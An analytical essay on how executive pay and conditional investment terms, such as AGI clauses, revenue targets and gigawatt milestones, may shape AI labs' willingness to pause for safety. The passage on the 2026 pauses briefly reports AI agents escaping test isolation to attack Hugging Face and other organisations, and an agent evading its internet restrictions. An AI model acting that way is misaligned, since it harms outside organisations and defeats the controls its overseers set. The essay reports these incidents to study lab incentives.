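Executives can lose a fortune in a crash and still gain from the strategy that led to it. Suppose a risky strategy adds $10 million a year to an executive's bonus for six years, then wipes out $50 million of the executive's shares in the seventh. The executive is $10 million better off than without the strategy. The strategy is even more attractive if the crash might never come, or might come after the executive retires.

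Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't see the collapse coming, since they would otherwise have sold everything. They argue that pay gave the executives a reason to take excessive risks, but they don't claim to prove that the executives acted on it. A study of two failed banks couldn't prove that without surviving banks to compare them with. Both papers' figures can be right, because one covers shares held at a single date just before the crisis and the other covers money withdrawn over the preceding years.

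Given this dispute, a large shareholding is poor evidence that an AI lab executive will be cautious. It would be more useful to know how many shares the executive can sell before the consequences of a decision appear.

### Scientists and lemonade stands

In research, sponsors want people to risk failure by trying something new. Manso's theory predicts that paying for each success discourages this.

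In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso tested the prediction in a laboratory. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, starting with a previous manager's modestly profitable plan. In each round, participants could make small changes to that plan or look for a better one by moving the stand and drastically changing the recipe. The previous manager hadn't used the best location, and most first attempts there lost money.

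One group earned a fixed wage. A second received half of their profits over all 20 rounds, according to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*. The third received half of their profits from the last ten rounds only, so failures in the first ten did not reduce their pay. By the end, about 80 per cent of the third group had settled on the best location, compared with about 60 per cent of those on a fixed wage and 40 per cent of those paid from all 20 rounds. In further tests, the threat of being fired for poor early results reduced experimentation, and a payment on dismissal partly restored it.

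SmartCompany reports that the study had 379 participants, which is reasonable for a laboratory study, but their task was short and harmless and had a best answer. A team from Shanghai and Singapore has since set out to repeat the study. Its AEA RCT Registry entry, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, listed the trial as ongoing, with an end date of April 2026.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same effect among working biologists. According to MIT News, they compared funding from the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large non-profit, with standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of life science. HHMI supports scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. NIH grants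 are shorter, pay for a project specified in advance and are harder to renew after a failure.

The researchers compared 73 HHMI investigators with several hundred NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. HHMI support was associated with about 39 per cent more publications overall and 96 per cent more among the most-cited 1 per cent of papers. The HHMI scientists also moved into new topics more often and published more papers that few people cited, as one would expect if they took more risks.

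HHMI picks scientists it expects to do very well. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for the scientists' earlier records, but HHMI's selectors may have spotted promise that publication records don't show. HHMI also gives its scientists more money than a typical NIH grant, so the longer horizon may not explain all of the difference in results.

These studies suggest that an investor who pays an AI lab for each quarterly gain on a benchmark will get more small improvements to known methods and fewer new methods. This could make AI development safer or less safe, because a new method could be much harder to control than known ones, or easier. Neither study measured harm to anyone outside the experiment or laboratory.

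### Sales staff and quarterly thresholds

Milestone payments resemble quarterly sales targets because a small difference in timing can greatly change pay. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a leading business software vendor that paid its sales staff a higher commission rate as their sales for the quarter grew.

Suppose a salesperson earns a commission of 5 per cent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15 per cent on anything above it. Two $1 million deals would earn the salesperson $100,000 in total if they close in different quarters, and $200,000 if they close in the same quarter. The salesperson could offer the second customer a 20 per cent discount to sign early and still earn $170,000. The vendor would lose $200,000 of revenue and gain only an earlier signature.

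Larkin found that staff routinely timed deals to suit their commission, and agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would raise their own pay. The mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue. He also tested whether the company was choosing to charge some customers less, but this didn't explain the pattern.

The study covers one company, and the damage was purely financial. But a lab facing a payment deadline could make a similar trade by cutting testing time, as a salesperson does by cutting the price. Larkin's results make it plausible that people will look for such trades, since the salespeople were experienced and knew exactly where their thresholds lay. The results don't show that people would accept a danger to others as readily as they accept a lower price for their employer.

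### Boeing's promise to Southwest

In December 2011 Southwest Airlines became the first customer to place a firm order for the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft its pilots already flew. Boeing agreed to take $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the pilots needed flight simulator training, which is expensive for an airline and takes pilots off the schedule. The initial order was for 150 aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose $150 million.

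Two of the new aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an investigation by the US House transportation committee, lists the Southwest contract among the financial pressures on the programme.

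The term was a capability payment in reverse, because Boeing would lose money if the aircraft failed to meet a standard. The standard was that existing 737 pilots could fly it after a short computer course. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), would decide whether the aircraft met it, but much of the FAA's information about the aircraft came from Boeing, so the trigger was less independent than it looked.

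This gave Boeing a reason to avoid design changes that pilots would have to learn about. One of its engineers said in an internal complaint that managers had turned down a system for cross-checking airspeed readings, partly because of its cost and partly because it might affect pilot training. The system might have helped detect the faulty sensor data.

The link to disclosure is easier to document. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff warned that calling MCAS a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact", and proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds, and it did not tell the FAA about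 the test.

In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed, not knowing that Boeing had made the system more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. They also approved training without a simulator. The following year Lion Air, the Indonesian airline that later suffered the first crash, was considering simulator training, but Boeing staff talked the airline out of it. In January 2020, with the aircraft grounded worldwide, Boeing recommended simulator training for every 737 MAX pilot.

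The committee's evidence shows that Boeing treated avoiding simulator training as a central goal and withheld information that threatened it, but not that the Southwest rebate caused either decision. Other airlines also wanted cheap training, and Boeing was afraid of losing them to the Airbus A320neo, a rival aircraft that was already selling well. Boeing would therefore have had a strong reason to avoid simulator training even without the rebate. No document in the report shows an engineer choosing to rely on one sensor to save the $1 million per aircraft. In 2022 a Texas jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of defrauding airlines, so it is still partly unclear who deliberately misled whom.

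The rebate alone is also an odd motive, because the crashes and grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, more than 100 times the $150 million that the rebate put at risk on Southwest's first order. For a company that cared only about money, saving that $150 million would be worth it only if doing so raised the chance of such a disaster by less than 0.75 percentage points. Boeing's managers may well have believed the added risk was that small, as bank executives believed in their mortgage investments.

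An AI contract could easily contain a similar term. A lab might promise a hospital a lower price if the health regulator decides that doctors must check every answer its model gives. The lab would then have a reason to describe a risky new feature as a small update, and if the regulator relied on that description, its decision would not be an independent basis for setting the price.

### Accidents too rare to count

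The American bank noticed its mistake within about a year. Its risk managers checked the pilot every month, saw more defaults than expected, and persuaded the bank to return everyone to a fixed salary in 2006. Each default cost a limited sum, and the defaults were frequent enough to reveal a pattern.

An AI lab may not get such a warning. Suppose a bonus raised the yearly chance of a serious accident at a lab from 1 per cent to 1.3 per cent, about the same proportion by which the loan bonus raised defaults. Over ten years, ten labs would together have an average of one accident without the bonus and 1.3 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A researcher would need roughly 20,000 years of lab operation with the bonus, and as many without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A severe enough accident would also do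 too much harm for anyone to wait for even one as evidence.

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they differ in size, ownership and culture as well as in how they pay people. They also change their methods so often that last year's record may be little help in judging this year's risk. Two labs rarely do the same work under different contracts, so they are hard to compare in the way a bank can compare two groups of officers who sell the same loan.

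Researchers could still study the behaviour that comes before an accident. Agarwal and Ben-David saw loan officers approve more loans and give less weight to their own risk ratings, without waiting for a bank to fail. A lab that gave launch bonuses to half its teams could compare how many planned safety tests each group finished before release, how long the tests took and how often someone recommended a delay.

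## What must an AI lab achieve to receive investors' money?

Most published conditions on investors' money concern sales, computing capacity or a stock market listing. Two large agreements with OpenAI may have come closer to paying for capability. For years, what OpenAI owed Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies removed that condition in April 2026. Amazon promised OpenAI $35 billion on conditions it only partly disclosed, then paid the full amount before the one disclosed condition was met.

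### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. It obtained a licence to use OpenAI's technology and, later, a share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI excluded AGI from these terms and listed the exclusion among the safeguards for its charitable mission. On its website, OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Its board, which governed OpenAI on behalf of a charity, would decide when OpenAI had built such a system.

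The exclusion also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early. If OpenAI had sales of $40 billion a year and owed Microsoft 20 per cent of them, the rate press reports usually give, declaring AGI would save it $8 billion a year. Microsoft would lose that money and go without OpenAI's newest technology, so it gained from each month that the board did not declare AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft later made it much harder for OpenAI to declare that it had reached AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under terms the companies had agreed in 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its early investors could then receive. WIRED reported in 2025 that Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had passed this test.

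The profit test protected Microsoft, because a company that was losing money would struggle to show that its systems could earn $100 billion. To pass the test, OpenAI would also need to build something customers would pay for, whereas a system that made great scientific discoveries might count as AGI under the website's definition. Because the test concerned what the systems could earn, an auditor could not have settled a dispute by adding up what they had earned so far.

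In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that the revenue share would continue until the panel did so, with the payments spread over a longer period. OpenAI still stood to gain from declaring AGI, but only if the panel confirmed the claim. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe a test for AGI.

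Under these terms, Microsoft would lose less if OpenAI declared AGI. It kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails that the companies did not describe. It would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft might even have gained from a declaration of AGI. It had won the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology for this before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. If the thresholds were upper limits, a declaration would have freed Microsoft from them. This probably mattered little in 2025, because the companies had set the thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

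Six months later, the companies replaced the AGI condition with an end date of 2030 and a total cap, and left the percentage unchanged. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, and Microsoft's licence through 2032 is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026).

If the cap were $40 billion and the share 20 per cent, for example, OpenAI would owe Microsoft nothing more after $200 billion of sales, whether or not anyone thought it had built AGI. Microsoft now profits mainly as a large shareholder in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *openai and microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft used to have a reason to deny that OpenAI had reached AGI, but now has a reason to welcome the news if it would lead other investors to pay more for OpenAI's shares.

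### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI

In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion in the coming months "when certain conditions are met". According to GeekWire, the contract allowed Amazon to buy the remaining shares at any time, but required it to do so only once the conditions were met.

Either of two events would oblige Amazon to pay. If OpenAI prepared to list on the stock market, Amazon would have to buy all the remaining shares within four weeks of being told, or within five business days of OpenAI publishing its prospectus, whichever was later. If the "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred, Amazon would have five business days to buy them. The obligation would lapse on 31 December 2028, or earlier if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ended.

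Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) omits some information, including the definition of the Mandatory Funding Event. According to a note at the top, the omitted information is "not material" and is of a kind Amazon treats as confidential. A condition worth $35 billion may be immaterial to Amazon's shareholders, but it could have been very important to OpenAI.

Several news organisations have linked $35 billion of Amazon's investment in OpenAI to AGI. Two days before the deal, The Information reported that this money could depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or going public. CNA's *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, a Reuters story, repeated the claim but noted that the terms were still under negotiation and that Reuters could not verify them. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) attributes a similar claim to the Financial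 Times. It also quotes Amazon's first-quarter report, which refers to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones", so there may have been more than one milestone.

Neither the filed contract nor public remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, settle whether Amazon's deal includes a payment that falls due at AGI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a signal that the deal had no AGI clause. But he was talking about deals that end at AGI, as the revenue share with Microsoft once did, and a deal could still include a payment due at that point.

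If the trigger was AGI, OpenAI could have collected $35 billion about a week after establishing that AGI had been reached. That would have given a lab that was running out of cash a strong reason to claim AGI on thin evidence. OpenAI could also get the money by going public, so that reason would have been weaker if a listing was close.

Amazon eventually paid even though OpenAI had not gone public. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). Amazon did not explain why. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek news report based on the Financial Times, states that OpenAI had met neither condition and that the last instalment arrived in the final week of July.

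The timing suggests that Amazon chose to pay, at least at first. A Mandatory Funding Event would have required it to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, but Amazon bought them in at least two parts. The event could still have occurred after the $13.7 billion payment and forced Amazon to pay the rest.

Amazon had its own reasons to invest. On the day of the deal, OpenAI agreed to spend a further $100 billion over eight years on Amazon's cloud services and to use about two gigawatts of computing capacity built on Amazon's chips. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant.) GeekWire also reports that Amazon's commitment came to $34,999,999,447.98 because the share price didn't divide evenly into $35 billion. This implies that the companies had fixed the price in February. If OpenAI's value rose afterwards, Amazon could gain by buying at the old price,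 whether or not OpenAI had met any milestone.

A payer that might pay anyway gives the lab less reason to meet the condition. Let *q* be the chance that Amazon would have paid the $35 billion even if OpenAI missed its milestone. Meeting the milestone is then worth only (1 − *q*) × $35 billion to OpenAI, or $7 billion if *q* is 0.8. Outsiders can't work out *q* from a contract, and before July 2026 most would probably have guessed much too low.

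### Revenue and chips at Anthropic

The large conditional investments in Anthropic are Google's $30 billion, which depends on revenue, and Amazon's $15 billion, which depends on computing capacity. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the revenue figures in Google's condition and the units of capacity in Amazon's, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to meeting either one.

Google's targets could discourage Anthropic from turning away customers who misuse Claude. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On its revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months of the year, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These customers probably include other AI labs that use Claude's answers to train their own models. If Anthropic were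 just short of one of Google's targets, cutting off these customers could delay a payment. There is no evidence that Anthropic has kept them for this reason, but a contract that counted only revenue from permitted uses would remove the incentive to do so.

Press reports give very different totals for Amazon's investment in Anthropic, mainly because they count different things. EconoTimes reports that Amazon bought $8 billion of convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and made two $5 billion share purchases in the second quarter of 2026, for a total of $18 billion paid by 30 June 2026. The second share purchase came from a $20 billion financing facility, leaving $15 billion that Amazon may still have to provide.

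The $15 billion and the $18 billion add up to $33 billion, the total commitment that LiFO reports. The $25 billion figure that some outlets used in April covers only the new money, which is the first $5 billion of shares and the whole $20 billion facility. Much larger figures refer to the value of Amazon's holdings, which Amazon put at about $74 billion at the end of March, according to the accounts that Calcbench quotes. Their value has since risen above $100 billion.

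Amazon may partly control whether Anthropic meets the conditions for Amazon's investment. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business between May 2026 and April 2036, so Amazon will supply much of the computing capacity that Anthropic uses. If a milestone depends on Amazon's data centres, finishing one late could delay Amazon's payment to Anthropic.

Broadcom, which designs chips, finances Anthropic by leasing equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and agreeing to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of the quarterly rent. According to Rijo, Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. The notes normally carry interest of 9 per cent a year, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. After five years, $1 billion of notes would grow to about $1.56 billion. Notes issued in what the contract calls a Breach Period carry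 13 per cent interest, and $1 billion of those would grow to about $1.90 billion.

The notes become available to Anthropic when the rent falls due, not when it achieves a particular goal. They let Anthropic use far more chips than it can pay for out of current income, and the debt is easiest to repay if the business keeps growing quickly. A lab with large compounding debts has a reason to raise its revenue even if no investor has set it a target.

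### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. About $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. Six suppliers also bought $26 billion of shares privately: AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

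Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering and the private sale add about $105 billion, for a total of roughly $237 billion before any spending since September. None of this money depends on a later result. The $45 billion that Google and Amazon had promised on conditions is about a fifth as much.

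The conditional part of the funding may also have shrunk. A March 2026 agreement allowed Google to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price, and any purchase would reduce the funding left under a linked financing agreement. Alphabet took part in the private sale, so it has probably now invested some of the money that was previously conditional.

In principle, a lab with plenty of cash can afford to miss a milestone, but Anthropic's commitments exceed its cash. It has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months. Even with no income from customers, its cash at the end of September would cover payments at that rate for almost two years. After that, it would need continued growth or new investors.

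The listing has also given Anthropic a public share price, which opened at $111.50 and valued the company at around $2 trillion. A fall of 2.25 per cent would take $45 billion off that value, as much as all the conditional funding from Google and Amazon. Shareholders would bear the loss and Anthropic would keep its cash, but raising money by selling new shares would become more expensive.

Shareholders have little power to make Anthropic hurry. Its seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this means its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects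 and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares, but they can't vote out the people who ordered it. But the founders are large shareholders, so they would also lose money if the share price fell.

### Payments for each gigawatt

Chip companies have also offered OpenAI money for building data centres. In September 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt of Nvidia systems came into operation. The companies planned at least ten gigawatts, which works out to about $10 billion per gigawatt.

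The letter didn't bind either company, and that November Nvidia warned in its accounts that they might never reach a final agreement. In February 2026, Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round. According to CNA, The Information reported that Nvidia planned to pay in three instalments over the year. Public descriptions of the deal don't tie these instalments to gigawatts. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an investor conference that a $100 billion investment was probably no longer going to happen.

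In October 2025, OpenAI signed a firm agreement with AMD, Nvidia's main rival, to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The first part vests when OpenAI deploys the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026, and the rest vests as OpenAI's purchases grow to six gigawatts.

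For OpenAI to receive all 160 million shares, it must deploy the chips and AMD's share price must reach a series of targets, the last of them $600. At that price, the shares would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial milestones, but these don't appear to concern what its models can do, because AMD described them as the steps needed to deploy its chips at scale. OpenAI has until October 2030 to use the warrant.

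The share price targets make this arrangement partly circular. Investors may pay more for AMD's shares because OpenAI is buying its chips. The higher share price helps OpenAI receive more AMD shares, which it could sell to pay for more chips. OpenAI would lose part of this reward if it slowed its purchases, even if it did so because it had decided to train fewer large models.

The table lists the main conditional arrangements, including two that the companies have completed or replaced.

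| Payer and lab | Sum | Trigger | Deadline | Published safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to OpenAI | $35bn, paid in full by July 2026 | An undisclosed event or a stock market listing, unless Amazon chose to pay sooner | 31 December 2028 | None |
| Google to Anthropic | Up to $30bn | Revenue targets, figures withheld | None reported | None reported |
| Amazon to Anthropic | Up to $15bn, in tranches of $5bn | Computing capacity, units withheld | None reported | None reported |
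| Broadcom to Anthropic | Up to $42bn, as notes in place of rent | Rent falling due on leased equipment | None reported | None reported |
| Nvidia to OpenAI | Up to $100bn, replaced by a $30bn investment | Each gigawatt in operation | None announced | None |
| AMD to OpenAI | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Gigawatts deployed, AMD's share price, and technical and commercial milestones | October 2030 | None |

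No company in these cases has announced a payment that depends on passing a safety test. The redacted passages could contain such a condition, but a company would have little reason to hide a term that made it look responsible. The closest public term was a promise of guardrails on Microsoft's use of models built after AGI. It restricted how Microsoft could use a dangerous system but would not have reduced OpenAI's funding if OpenAI built one.

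### The price of a pause

If a lab discovers a danger during testing and stops training new models for six months, the cost of stopping depends heavily on what kind of condition its investors have set for releasing their money.

If a $35 billion payment depends on a capability and has no deadline, a lab that pauses development for six months receives the money six months late. At an interest rate of 9 per cent a year, the delay costs the lab about $1.5 billion. A deadline can make the pause much more expensive. If the pause lowers the lab's chance of reaching the milestone in time by ten percentage points, the lab also loses $3.5 billion on average. If the deadline falls during the pause and the lab hasn't yet reached the milestone, it loses the whole $35 billion. Amazon's 2028 deadline was almost three years away when it signed with OpenAI, so a short pause early on would probably have cost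 OpenAI little.

A lab can work towards a revenue target by selling its existing models while it stops training new ones, though it may later lose customers to rivals with better models. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year and had grown 47 per cent in three months. Suppose an investor had promised a payment when this yearly rate passed $140 billion. Anthropic would reach that level in two quarters if growth continued at the same pace, or in four if a pause in training cut growth to 20 per cent a quarter.

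Customers may respond quickly to the quality of a model. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because users disliked several of its new models and OpenAI had released an impressive one. He also mentions seasonal changes in demand and a problem with data retention, so it isn't clear how much of the slowdown came from the models. A two-week pause probably wouldn't affect customers this way, but a six-month pause might.

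A lab can pause training without losing an investor's payments if they are tied to computing capacity, because builders go on installing chips either way. The lab can use the chips to serve customers or for safety research. But it still has to pay for them, and the sums are large enough that it would find it hard to leave the chips idle. Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months come to about $5.8 billion a month, and if it had drawn all $42 billion of Broadcom's notes, six months of interest would add about $1.9 billion to its debt.

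However, if the pause makes OpenAI order fewer chips, the company would take longer to earn its AMD shares and might not earn all of them by 2030. A trigger based on gigawatts puts little pressure on a lab that pauses for a few weeks, and more on one that decides it should build smaller models for several years.

A payment that depends on a stock market listing is harder to assess. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027. A long pause in development just before a sale of shares could lower the price or deter investors, but so could a serious accident, so a lab preparing for a listing has reasons both to avoid pausing and to be careful.

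### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking ability, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It announced this on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

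OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, later reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within the company's limits in internal tests.

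Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly. It reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These cases show that labs with conditional funding will sometimes stop, but they don't show what part the funding terms played. Amazon had already paid the last of its $50 billion when OpenAI announced its August pause, so OpenAI no longer had to reach the undisclosed milestone to get that money, and pausing could not put it at risk.

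Anthropic is the better test, because it could still receive up to $45 billion from Google and Amazon when it paused. However, that money depended on revenue and computing capacity, and a partial pause of a few weeks would have had little effect on either. Anthropic could keep selling Claude, and its revenue still rose by 47 per cent that quarter. It also had enough cash to wait for the conditional money.

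Both labs had strong reasons to stop that were unrelated to their investors' terms. The break-ins had become public, other organisations had suffered from them, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. In terms of the *pB* − *aL* example, the incidents raised each lab's estimates of *a*, the chance of an accident, and *L*, the loss it would bear. Stopping is harder when a danger is still hypothetical and only a few testers have seen signs of it.

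On the day Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it needed to be confident in their safety, and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz, however, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow the most advanced development only if the whole industry does. Both could be true if Amodei meant delaying a particular model that had failed its tests and the prospectus concerns a general slowdown.

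A pause would be better evidence of how payment terms affect a lab if it cost the lab a large sum. For example, a lab might have to decide whether to pause when it is short of cash, a month from the deadline for a $10 billion capability payment, and worried by a test result that nobody outside the lab has seen. No lab is publicly known to have faced that choice in 2026.

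## What are AI researchers and executives paid for?

Whether a lab pauses depends on the people who run it and test its models. Most of the public information about their pay is about rewards for staying in the job. Researchers at leading labs receive much of their pay in shares that vest over time. At Anthropic, most of these shares also depended on the company going public. Elon Musk has awards with technical milestones at two of his companies, but the milestones are mostly based on numbers of products and customers and on computing capacity.

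### Paid to stay

In August 2025, shortly before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI promised a one-time award to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its staff. The Verge reported that the sums ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, and that staff could take them in cash, shares or a mix of both. OpenAI spread the award over two years in quarterly instalments, so staff had to stay to collect it, though its timing made it look like a launch bonus. Safety teams received the award too.

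An award that vests over time discourages employees from resigning in protest more than it discourages them from objecting internally. Suppose someone has a $2 million award that vests at $250,000 a quarter over two years. They give up $1 million if they resign after a year because they think a model is dangerous. If they stay and argue for a delay, they lose nothing unless the company dismisses them for it.

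OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper also reported that in December OpenAI stopped making new staff wait six months for their first shares to vest. OpenAI said new staff should be able to take risks at work without fearing dismissal before receiving any shares. This reasoning resembles Manso's argument that job security encourages people to try new methods.

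Meta made the largest known offers to individual researchers in 2025, when it was hiring for a new AI laboratory. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years. Bloomberg reported a package of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had led a team building AI models at Apple, and said that he might not collect all of it if he left early or Meta's shares did badly. Under these conditions, Pang's pay would depend on whether he stayed and how Meta's shares performed, not on whether his own work succeeded.

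Anthropic pays staff largely in restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to deliver shares later. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most require four years of service and also carry what accountants call a performance condition. This condition required only that the registration statement for Anthropic's share sale take effect, regardless of how well anyone performed, and that happened in November 2026.

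At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $26.8 billion of expense still to record for share awards it had already made. That is roughly $5 million for each of the about 5,300 employees it had in September, although some of the awards belong to people who aren't employees, and individual amounts vary widely. For several months, much of this wealth depended on the company's upcoming listing, which a serious accident could have delayed.

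The company's leaders had similar terms. Dario Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In June of that year he received 1,717,000 RSUs and 992,500 options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, here $2.38. His reported pay counts the two awards at $13.3 million, about three-quarters of the total, but they would be worth about $222 million at the listing price of $83 a share. Neither award depended on Claude's capabilities or safety. The options vested monthly, and the RSUs depended on continued service and the listing.

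The yearly award may matter less to founders than the shares they already hold. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026) reports that Courtney Yu of Equilar, which analyses executive pay, told Reuters that founders who run their companies typically own enough shares to live off that wealth.

### Bonuses that outsiders can't see

A lab could pay a team for passing a benchmark, launching a model on time or publishing a striking result, and outsiders might never know. In both China and the US, employment contracts are private, and companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange usually don't have to publish how they pay people. Listed companies have to disclose more, but mainly about their most senior people. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, details the pay of three executives but gives mostly totals for thousands of other employees.

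Press reports are also unrepresentative. A $250 million offer is more newsworthy than a $20,000 bonus for a good benchmark score, so reporters are more likely to hear about it, even if such bonuses are more common.

A lab can also reward a launch without promising to do so in a contract. If a manager divides a yearly bonus pool by judgement and gives the largest share to the team behind a successful model, the next team will notice. Prendergast predicts that employers avoid explicit performance contracts in complex jobs, which suggests that much of the reward for capability work comes through discretionary bonuses, promotions and a larger share of the lab's computing power. Outsiders would struggle to find such rewards even if they could read every contract.

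### Musk's milestones

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award for Musk of up to 423.7 million shares, about 12 per cent of the company, in 12 tranches. For each tranche, Tesla's market value must reach a new level, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last. The first tranche also requires "Any 1 of the 12 Operational Milestones" (Meridian Compensation Partners, 2025), the second any two, and so on.

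Four of the milestones concern products:

- "20 million vehicles delivered"
- "10 million active FSD subscriptions"
- "1 million robots delivered"
- "1 million robotaxis in commercial operation"

FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software. The other eight targets are for profit before interest, tax and some other costs, and range from $50 billion to $400 billion. If Tesla's market value also rose high enough, Musk could earn eight tranches by meeting the profit targets, even if Tesla delivered no robots.

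Tesla can reach the vehicle milestone without any advance in AI. Its chair, Robyn Denholm, noted before the vote that the company had delivered just over 8 million cars, so it would need to sell about 12 million more. The subscription milestone depends on the number of customers, and the robot milestone depends on the number of deliveries, regardless of what the robots can do. The robotaxi milestone is the closest to a capability payment, because a driverless taxi needs software that drives safely enough for regulators to allow the car on the road. Texas, for example, introduced a statewide permit system for driverless vehicles in September 2025, as R&D World reports.

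None of the 12 milestones is a safety standard. A crash could still cost Musk a tranche if it led regulators to withdraw permits or customers to cancel subscriptions. This incentive protects the public only to the extent that regulators and customers learn about problems and respond to them.

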